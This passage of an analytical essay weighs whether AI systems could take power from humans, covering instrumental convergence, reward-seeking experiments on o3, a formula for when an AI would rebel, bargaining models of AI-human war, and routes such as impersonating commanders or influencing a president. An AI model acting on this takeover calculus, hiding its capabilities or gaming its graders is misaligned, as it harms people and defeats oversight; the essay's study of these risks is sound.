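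Harari compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, a fifth-century British king. In a story that Harari calls part myth and part history, Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves.

Harari said much the same on an American television programme in 2025. Anoush Margaryan, then a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to him in *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), which appeared on the institute's website but expressed only her own view. She argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on what it does, which machines currently can't do. She also argues that calling AI an agent takes agency away from ordinary people and, in effect, gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines.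 She wants AI to remain an advanced tool "firmly under human control".

Harari and Margaryan disagree partly about the meaning of "agent". Harari means something that makes decisions, and Margaryan means something closer to a person, so both could be right about AI. Neither definition settles whether anyone can stop the system. Margaryan is also partly saying how people *ought* to build and use AI, and someone can agree with that while doubting that people will do it.

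Harari's story supports the force argument more than he may have intended. The mercenaries made their own decisions, but they took Britain because they were armed and the Britons could not drive them out. An AI that fights a king's wars might end up in the same position, but one that drafts his contracts would have no weapons.

In *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) summarises a talk by Harari published in October. Harari argues that a banker who can't use an axe can still clear a forest by moving documents through the financial system, and that an AI could do the same. Neely finds most of the talk speculative, but he keeps the point that a system has institutional power once an organisation connects its outputs to money and permissions, whatever anyone calls it. He suggests asking which decisions the system can trigger without a human signature,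 and who can contest them. These questions are more useful than arguing over the word "agent". However, the banker's documents work only because courts and police will enforce them.

### Building AI that stays a tool

Some researchers want to keep AI a tool by restricting what anyone builds. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be very powerful and still be what he calls "Tool AI". An example would be a program that designs proteins better than any chemist but can do nothing else.

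Aguirre wants governments to prevent the full combination by measuring and capping the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Developers who combined all three properties anyway would be strictly liable for any harm, and the most capable systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built them. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

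The proposal does not require a scientific breakthrough, but it has to take effect quickly. The agents of late 2026 already have considerable autonomy and generality, and a fixed cap on computing power would allow more capable systems each year as training methods improved. Aguirre relies on states to act against a rival, as premise 3 of the force argument does, but he thinks the political will is still missing.

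*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of AI, called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Its training would aim at the best explanation of the data and would not depend on what happened in the world after it answered. That addresses Yudkowsky's worry about a program that chooses its outputs by their effect on the reader. A prediction can still influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, so the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

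Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI for scientific research, including research on safer superintelligence, and as a guardrail. Whenever an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had set. The proposal accepts much of Branwen's argument: agents will exist, and human reviewers will be too slow for them. It therefore has another machine do the checking, while people decide how much risk to allow. The system is still a research plan, and it is not yet known whether something without agency can understand an agent's plans well enough to judge them.

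### Who can correct it, how fast and at what cost

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, treat autonomy as relative and able to rise or fall. At the first of their three levels, an AI achieves objectives that someone else has set. At the second it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third it develops its own objectives. They call an AI fully autonomous only if it both reaches the third level and has no responsible human oversight, so whether it is fully autonomous depends partly on the people around it. Whether it is a directed tool also depends on them, which is easier to see in cases that mostly don't involve AI.

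| Case | Who can correct it | How fast | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard dog | A handler within earshot | Seconds | Very little, unless it has already bitten someone |
| Mercenary company | An employer who can withhold pay or send other troops | Days to months | Anything from lost wages to a war |
| Corporation | Directors, shareholders, regulators and courts | Days to years | Legal fees, lost jobs, interrupted services |
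| Missile after launch | Often nobody; an operator, if it has a data link and can abort | Seconds, or never | The price of the missile |
| AI agent running for a week without review | Its user, or the company whose computers it runs on | Seconds, once somebody notices | Lost work, and whatever it has already done |

A police dog has aims of its own and reacts faster than its handler can think, but police use dogs as tools every day. A missile has no aims in any ordinary sense and does exactly what its operator set it to do, but it is harder to correct than the dog because the operator often can't direct it after launch. People accept this because the flight is short and the operator has chosen the target. Adewumi and colleagues cite a stricter standard for autonomous weapons, under which meaningful human control includes the power to suspend an attack.

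A king can dismiss mercenaries fairly safely if he also has a loyal army, which Vortigern lacked. Correcting a corporation is slow, but the people in it can refuse an order or report a crime. Harari pointed out at Davos that when the law treats a company as a person, human executives still make its decisions. If an AI made them, the company would lose this human check.

The AI agent is the easiest of the five to stop, but perhaps also to neglect. Correcting a problem includes the time needed to notice it and decide what to do, as well as to act. Switching off the agent may take seconds, but if nobody checks on it for a week, a problem can go unnoticed that long. Even a much shorter delay can be expensive. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Branwen thought this unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could have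 many humans checking its trades and stay profitable.

An agent's access matters as much as how long it runs. One that works only on a copy of some files can waste a week. If it can also pay suppliers, send emails and change software that customers are using, switching it off will not undo what it has done. Its user may also be wrong about what it can access, as developers discovered when their agents broke out of tests in 2026.

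Suppose a company uses an agent to order its supplies, and an accountant checks the orders every day. After six months without a mistake, she starts approving them unread, and when she leaves, the company doesn't replace her. The suppliers have connected their own systems to the agent by then, and nobody remembers how to place an order by hand. The directors could have switched the agent off in the first week and lost only an afternoon. After two years, switching it off would close the business, even though its software and instructions haven't changed.

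## Whether an AI would want to rule and whether trying would pay

According to the force argument, AI systems will be unable to take power in the near future. A separate argument is that they would not want to, in which case human command of force hardly matters. But an AI that did want to rule would still have to decide whether an attempt was worth the risk, and human command of force would affect that decision.

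### No instinct to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors because clever primates rose in the group and left more offspring. But intelligence is only the ability to gain knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have such an instinct, and expect their intelligence to serve whatever goals people set.

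Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar point in 2015. Michael Shermer's Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes him saying that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker thought AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

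Zador and LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a sufficiently clever machine will want to rule simply because it is clever. But an AI might want power without having any instinct for it, because power would help it get other things, just as most people want money for what it buys. Zador and LeCun also assume that people can choose an AI's goals, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

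Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if it steers toward that outcome and changes what it does when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything.

### Power as a means to other ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of instrumental convergence. He argued that survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers, and would have to stop if someone switched it off.

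In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize this mathematically. Their model consists of states, moves between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. They define the power of a state as the value an agent could obtain from it by acting optimally, averaged over many different reward functions. A state with many options has high power because the agent is more likely to be able to reach whatever it values. Shutdown has low power because the agent can't move from it to any other state.

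A simple case shows why the result holds. Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down, and the other opens a door to nine rooms, any of which it can stay in for good. Each of the ten outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. The highest reward is equally likely to belong to any of the ten, so nine times out of ten the agent does best by going through the door. On average, the best reward behind the door is 0.9, while shutdown is worth 0.5.

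The theorem doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. For any reward function with a single highest value, nine-tenths of the ways to rearrange its rewards among the outcomes favour the door. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that most rearrangements of any reward function favour keeping more options open.

The theorem assumes perfect behaviour and counts all arrangements of the rewards equally, but trained systems don't behave perfectly and developers don't choose rewards at random. The agent in the example also gains its options without taking anything from anyone, so in Bales's terms it gains power to achieve things, not power over people.

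Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. A takeover requires AI systems that care so little about humanity's fate that they would be willing to disempower it to reach their goals. Thorstad argues that neither the theorem nor the informal arguments show that we should expect such systems.

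Thorstad is less convincing when he tests a language model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because someone told it to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives. This is good evidence that the model understands the instruction as people do, but only weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the means.

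Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes that we know nothing about her desires, which might be any at all. He then asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose certain kinds of action. He finds three biases:

- toward choices that leave less to chance;
- toward keeping her present desires;
- toward choices that give her more choices later.

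Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just make you wait. He also argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he would probably fail.

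Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin doubts that the leading accounts of what promoting a goal means support the claim that AIs with different goals would converge on dangerous behavior. He argues that extreme power need not serve a goal better than moderate power, and that disempowering humanity would have drawbacks as well as benefits. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't always wipe out their competitors, partly because they may care a little about people in other countries.

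Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the thesis. They point out that Gallow deals mostly with one-off decisions, whereas dangerous power-seeking would probably take many steps. They answer Sharadin by distinguishing goals with a natural limit, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, for which more resources are nearly always useful. Developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals. They also think an AI far superior to humans could easily disempower them, and so would sacrifice little by doing so.

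Gallow's objection applies to that last step. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says a takeover would have little downside for an AI is already assuming something about the AI's desires. If the AI cared even moderately about people, a takeover could be easy and still have a large downside for it.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), whether AI systems will pursue goals in a way that would make them want to rule. Grace starts from an ideal maximiser, which always takes the action that scores highest by its goal and so has a use for almost every resource in the universe. No real system can do the calculation this requires. Grace describes a spectrum of goal-directedness, with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, near the other, a machine that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

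Grace thinks much useful AI could stay well short of that end. A system might plan like someone trying to make Walmart profitable without looking for outlandish ways to do it. Customers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system guided by habits could still seek power if training had selected those habits for their usefulness. They also expect any very capable AI to plan, and so to notice that power is useful.

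Grace's other main objection is that an AI might not need to share human values exactly. People already differ in what they value, so a small error in an AI's values might be no worse than leaving the future to a stranger. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. If an AI's values left out boredom, for example, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose out of a drawing of a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do.

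The comparison has held up well for *knowledge* of human values, since language models now describe them fluently. It doesn't show that a model will act on that knowledge. Grace accepts that a system that only pretended to share its trainers' values could have almost any values.

### What training has produced so far

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

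*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

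Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the grader supposedly rewarded finishing, and 9% if it supposedly rewarded honesty. Copies of an early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The researchers put the information about the grader in documents rather than in the instructions because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test and respond to being tested.

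They found a similar trend in trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or company leaders. When two other authorities disagreed and the grader had no preference, training made little difference. They also found that training a separate OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

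These figures come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never meant to release in that form. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The second is much closer to what Bostrom feared.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

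Theorists have begun to explain when reward-seeking should appear. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which a system can improve either by learning a separate skill for each task or by reasoning about the grader. Practicing one skill helps mainly with similar tasks, but reasoning about the grader may help with nearly all of them. If it does, and training is varied enough, the system comes to rely on this reasoning, even if it was rare at the start. The model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. The same analysis could apply to power-seeking if power helped with enough of the training tasks.

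Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against real training runs. They hope to identify the pressures that favor misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

Wanting a high score is very different from wanting to rule. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives several reasons to think reward-seekers are less dangerous than an AI with long-term plans of its own. They are easy to satisfy, since developers can give them the score. They may care only about the current task, and would report another copy of themselves if that earned a reward. They also tend to misbehave early and visibly, because they have no reason to wait.

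Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, doesn't find this fully reassuring. A copy that picked up an ambitious goal during a long task might spread it to other copies through shared memory. Other people or AI systems could bribe a reward-seeker, because it wants so little. A reward-seeker that was capable enough might also decide that the surest way to get its reward was to take control of whoever hands it out. Redwood acknowledges that these scenarios are speculative, but they show how an AI could come to want power without any instinct to dominate.

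Training can also push the other way. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog in 2026 that mixing a small amount of training on beneficial traits into the usual data made a model more truthful and more open to correction, and improved its results in tests for deception and reward hacking. So Zador and LeCun seem right that today's training doesn't make a desire to dominate inevitable, but they were too confident that AI systems would pursue only the goals people set.

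### When an attempt would pay

Suppose that some AI would prefer ruling to obeying. Let *W* be the value of winning to that AI, *L* the value of trying and failing, and *S* the value of complying with its principals. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than *S* only if

*p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

The fraction on the right is the lowest chance of success at which trying makes sense. It measures where the value of compliance falls on the scale from failure to victory. Doubling all three values, or adding the same amount to each, leaves it unchanged.

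| The AI's situation | *W* | *L* | *S* | Tries if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance gets it much of what it wants | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Compliance gets it little | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Its developers will delete it next week anyway | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| It wants high scores, and developers grant them | 100 | 0 | 95 | 95% |
| Compliance gets it little, but failure would destroy other things it values | 100 | −50 | 10 | 40% |

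Human command of force affects *p* and sometimes *L*, while the treatment of AI systems affects *S*. If armies, police and security teams keep an AI's chance of success at 30%, the AI in the first row complies and the one in the second row rebels, even though both face the same force. The AI in the third row has nothing to lose, so an army can deter it only by reducing its chance of success to zero.

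Shermer quotes the science writer Michael Chorost as saying that an AI that wants anything will live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. That is true, and it makes deterrence possible. But people who rely only on punishment may lower *S* as well as *L*, and the threshold falls as *S* falls.

Whether an AI would rebel also depends on whether its goal has diminishing returns. Suppose that ruling would bring it a trillion units of resources, complying a million, and a failed rebellion one. If it values resources in simple proportion, it should rebel if its chance of success is above about one in a million. If it values every tenfold increase equally, the three outcomes are worth 12, 6 and 0 to it, and it should rebel only if its chance is above 50%. The most pessimistic writers generally imagine something like the first AI. An army might still defeat such an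 AI but could hardly deter it from trying.

The force argument can hold even if deterrence fails, because an AI that attacks and loses doesn't rule anyone, though the attempt could still kill many people. The relevant *p* is the AI's own estimate of its chance of winning, so an overconfident system might attack when it has no real prospect of success. The formula also treats the choice as a single decision, but an AI can usually comply today and try later.

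### Trade instead of war

Matthew Barnett, who has written on the economics of AI, argues that even an AI able to conquer the world would probably do better by trading with it. War wastes resources and may end in defeat, while an AI that works within the law can grow rich and buy what it wants. Weak humans would be easier to conquer, but an AI would gain less from conquering them because they would pose no threat. Barnett expects many competing AI systems, none able to overpower all the rest, operating under laws that descend from ours. Humans might keep their property and legal rights even after becoming relatively powerless. When he made this argument, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

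In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines the same idea with a standard model from the study of international conflict. Two sides dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of them and gives the winner the rest. If AI systems win with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to them and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives the AI systems between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides.

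So peace is likely in the model only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks both conditions could easily fail.

Suppose the AI systems put their chance of victory at 70% while people put it at 30%. Each side now expects 0.56 from war. Those expectations add up to 1.12, but there is only 1 to divide, so no split can satisfy both sides. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because benchmark scores don't translate into odds of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. He also expects people to be overconfident. Someone who is certain that AI can never be more than a docile tool will see no reason to offer it anything. Believing the force argument too firmly could have this effect.

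Trust is difficult because AI systems are growing more powerful. In a simple example, the pot pays out this year and again next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both payments, less a fifth. The AI systems would have a 10% chance of winning a war now but a 90% chance next year. If people attack now, they can expect 0.72 from each payment, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI systems might let them have the whole pot this year but will accept no less than 0.72 next year. People would then get at most 1.28, so they do better by attacking now.

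No promise made this year can solve the problem, because nobody can enforce it next year. Slower change might solve it. If the AI systems' chance rose only to 50%, people could get up to 1.6 by waiting, and peace would again be better for them than war. Goldstein cites research on human wars that likewise finds sudden shifts in power more dangerous than gradual ones. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, for example, to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

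This partly supports the force argument, because it gives people a strong reason to act early against a rising rival, as premise 3 says they will. But an AI that foresees this has a reason to hide how capable it is becoming, or to strike first, which weakens the argument. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off switch and stronger if people let it improve itself, so Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either question.

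His analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power. If they were vastly stronger, bargaining would matter little, just as people don't negotiate with ants.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, perhaps as citizens. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib have also argued for AI rights as a way to keep humans safe. In the formula, an AI that can own property and enforce contracts has a higher *S*, so it needs a better chance of success before rebellion is worthwhile. Redwood makes a more modest proposal for reward-seekers: give them most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate.

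Such deals work only if the AI has reason to believe people will keep them, but people control the courts and could take the rights away. Redwood warns that AI systems that learn from experience may notice if developers have lied to them and stop trusting later offers. People would have the same worry about the AI, since many generals have obeyed the law only until they were strong enough to overturn it.

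Generous terms can also make an AI more likely to rebel. The AI in the second row of the table gets little from compliance and rebels if its chance of success exceeds 10%. If its actual chance is 5%, it complies. Suppose people grant it property and the right to trade, which raises *S* to 60 and the threshold to 60%. If it uses its new wealth to buy computers, hire people and make itself hard to switch off, its chance might rise to 70%, and it would then rebel. A cap on its capabilities or wealth could prevent this, but only while people could enforce it.

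## Whether superior intelligence can win command of armed force

An AI's chance of winning, *p* in the formula above, depends largely on whether it could use its intelligence to take command of the armed force that people now control. Premises 1 and 2 of the force argument imply that intelligence alone would not be enough.

### The physicist and the president

Timothy Lee's main historical example, in his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission might make a new kind of bomb possible. He could not build one himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The US government then spent six years and billions of dollars on the weapon and employed tens of thousands of people. When it was ready, President Truman decided how to use it. Szilard had organised a petition asking Truman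 to give Japan a chance to surrender before bombing it, but Truman apparently never saw the petition.

Lee thinks a superintelligent AI with an idea for a weapon would be in Szilard's position. It would need engineers, money and laboratories, and would then have to keep control of what the engineers built. He also imagines sending a modern human back 100,000 years. Even a weapons expert would starve or be killed by neighbouring Neanderthals before managing to make a gun. Lee concludes that people owe their power over nature mainly to large societies of specialists, each using tools made by others.

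Lee's remedy is to keep people in charge of the physical world. Some AI systems will behave badly, if only because criminals and hostile governments will own some of them, and Lee thinks limiting the harm they can do is easier than preventing them from existing. He would keep the computers that run power stations and pipelines off the internet, keep human operators in control of military drones, and perhaps limit the number of self-driving cars if nobody can secure them against hackers.

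Lee asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important attacks on physical infrastructure in the previous 15 years. The expert named a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and a 2021 attack that closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days. Lee wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and ten times as damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to humanity's existence. That would be a thousand times as much damage in total, so "nuisance" seems too mild, and many attacks at once would be worse than the same number spread over years. But Lee is right that none of this amounts to conquest.

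People who start from a more alarming assumption have given similar advice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works on national security. In RAND's scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. The participants' priorities were tougher infrastructure, faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis. The exercise assumes the AI controls these systems, so it is not evidence that an AI could gain that control.

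### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader version of Lee's position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread over decades, through institutions that adapt to it, and think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

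Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should concentrate on power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can change the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Bales calls this power to achieve things, as distinct from power over people.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence in three stages, in which greater capability leads to greater power and greater power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can stop a very capable AI from becoming powerful, so they try to align it so that it won't use its power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but would intervene earlier, by preventing capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts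 of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods mostly from ordinary engineering. Companies can audit a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. Like Branwen, they expect that the person would start to approve actions without checking them, or that the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

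Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, nobody will put it in charge of a factory. Such testing should weed out systems that misunderstand their instructions. It would be less effective against the kind of system Carlsmith worried about, which understands its instructions and behaves well until misbehaving would serve its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect.

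Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their essay, since its capabilities are classified and its dynamics are unusual. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to use the essay to support the force argument, because armies hold most of the force. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mainly harms the country that built it. That is a reason to expect some caution with civilian AI, but not with military AI.

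### Forecasting and persuasion

Anyone who wanted to seize power would have to foresee how people would react and win some of them over. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argue that chance plays a large part in how events turn out, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve.

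The prediction about forecasting looked safer when they made it. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. Not all the questions are about geopolitics; typical ones in *FutureEval Spring Results* were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

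AI has done at least as well elsewhere. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used test. Several more systems had reached that level by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. In August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his view that language models were nowhere near the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes one of the AI forecasters. In September an AI won the cup for the first time, as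 reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

Some superforecasters are unimpressed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

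AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them, so the prediction still holds, though barely. There is also some sign of the ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) examined questions for which ForecastBench gave forecasters the current market price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. The price may already have been close to the best possible forecast, or markets may just be hard to beat.

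An AI planning a coup would need to know what a general would do if it made a particular move. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the experts he consulted still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions like this, though they expect it to improve gradually. But an AI system can work through a thousand variations of a question fairly cheaply, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

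Persuasion is harder to assess, because nobody can ethically test whether an AI could talk a soldier into treason. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people in existing tests give up little by being persuaded. In one set of tests, an AI tried either to change participants' beliefs, which required no sacrifice from them, or to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

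A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes a little closer. People took an online quiz for money while either a language model or a person paid for success tried to steer their answers. The model was more persuasive, even when it steered people toward wrong answers that reduced their earnings. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the losses were small and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. The quiz takers also didn't knowingly act against their own interest, because they were deceived about what it was, as fraud victims are.

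Lee accepts that an AI might trick gullible people into sending it money, but argues that a takeover would require accomplices who worked for months or years and kept the secret from their friends and families. He finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring that sort of loyalty, since it has no friends and can't meet anyone in person. Some users have since become deeply attached to chatbots, which makes such loyalty a little easier to imagine than it was in 2023, but joining a conspiracy would require much more than attachment.

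### Why soldiers obey

Lee's story about the bomb also supports an objection to the force argument. Truman was no stronger than Szilard and never touched the weapon. He could decide how to use it only because officers, engineers and aircrews did what he ordered.

Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern the many. He concluded in *Of the First Principles of Government* that every government rests only on opinion, because the governed always have more force than their governors. An emperor might have driven his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he must have led his guards "like men, by their opinion". The opinions Hume had in mind were that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property.

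Hume thought pay and fear were secondary. A guard who serves for money must believe his employer will still be in power on payday, which depends on everyone else continuing to obey. A tyrant can personally hurt only the people within his reach, and the rest fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders. Hume wrote in *Of the Original Contract* that the force of fleets and armies is "derived from authority".

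Command is a chain of obedience. A general commands a regiment if its colonel follows his orders, and the colonel obeys partly because he expects his fellow officers and his own soldiers to obey too. The force argument tends to treat human possession of armies as a physical barrier. If the barrier consists largely of beliefs about whom to obey, an AI good at changing beliefs might get past it without weapons of its own. It could try to pay people, persuade them, or impersonate someone they already obey.

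An AI would probably find it easiest to pay people for ordinary work. It might earn money by trading or steal it from a bank, and then hire programmers and couriers who did not know who employed them. Hiring an army would be much harder, for the reason Hume gave. The AI could use its money only while banks honoured its account, and a government that discovered who owned the account could freeze it. Soldiers would therefore agree to fight that government for the AI's money only if they believed the AI would win.

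Instead of persuading the public, an AI might only need to influence one person whom others already obey, such as a president who asks it for advice every day. The orders would come in the president's name, so officers would have no obvious reason to refuse them. But the AI would have influence rather than command, because the president could stop listening. To be obeyed in its own name, it would have to do without the attachment to old institutions that Hume thought so important. People might still accept its rule as useful if it had managed their affairs well for years, but that would look more like gradual disempowerment than a seizure of power.

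Impersonation is a quicker way to win command of soldiers. In October 1906 a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand Prussian captain's uniform and took command of some soldiers he met in Berlin. He led them to the town hall in nearby Köpenick, had them arrest the mayor, and left with the town's money. Police caught him ten days later.

An AI could impersonate a commander with a cloned voice or a forged message. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in discussions of AI and cyber risk expected AI to strengthen impersonation and other attacks on human trust, even as it helped defenders find and repair software flaws. But impersonation rarely works for long. The real general can call to contradict a false order, and armies use codes and second signatures to check important orders. An AI might get a few false orders carried out this way, but to rule,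 it would need people to keep obeying after they had checked with one another.

### Strength in numbers

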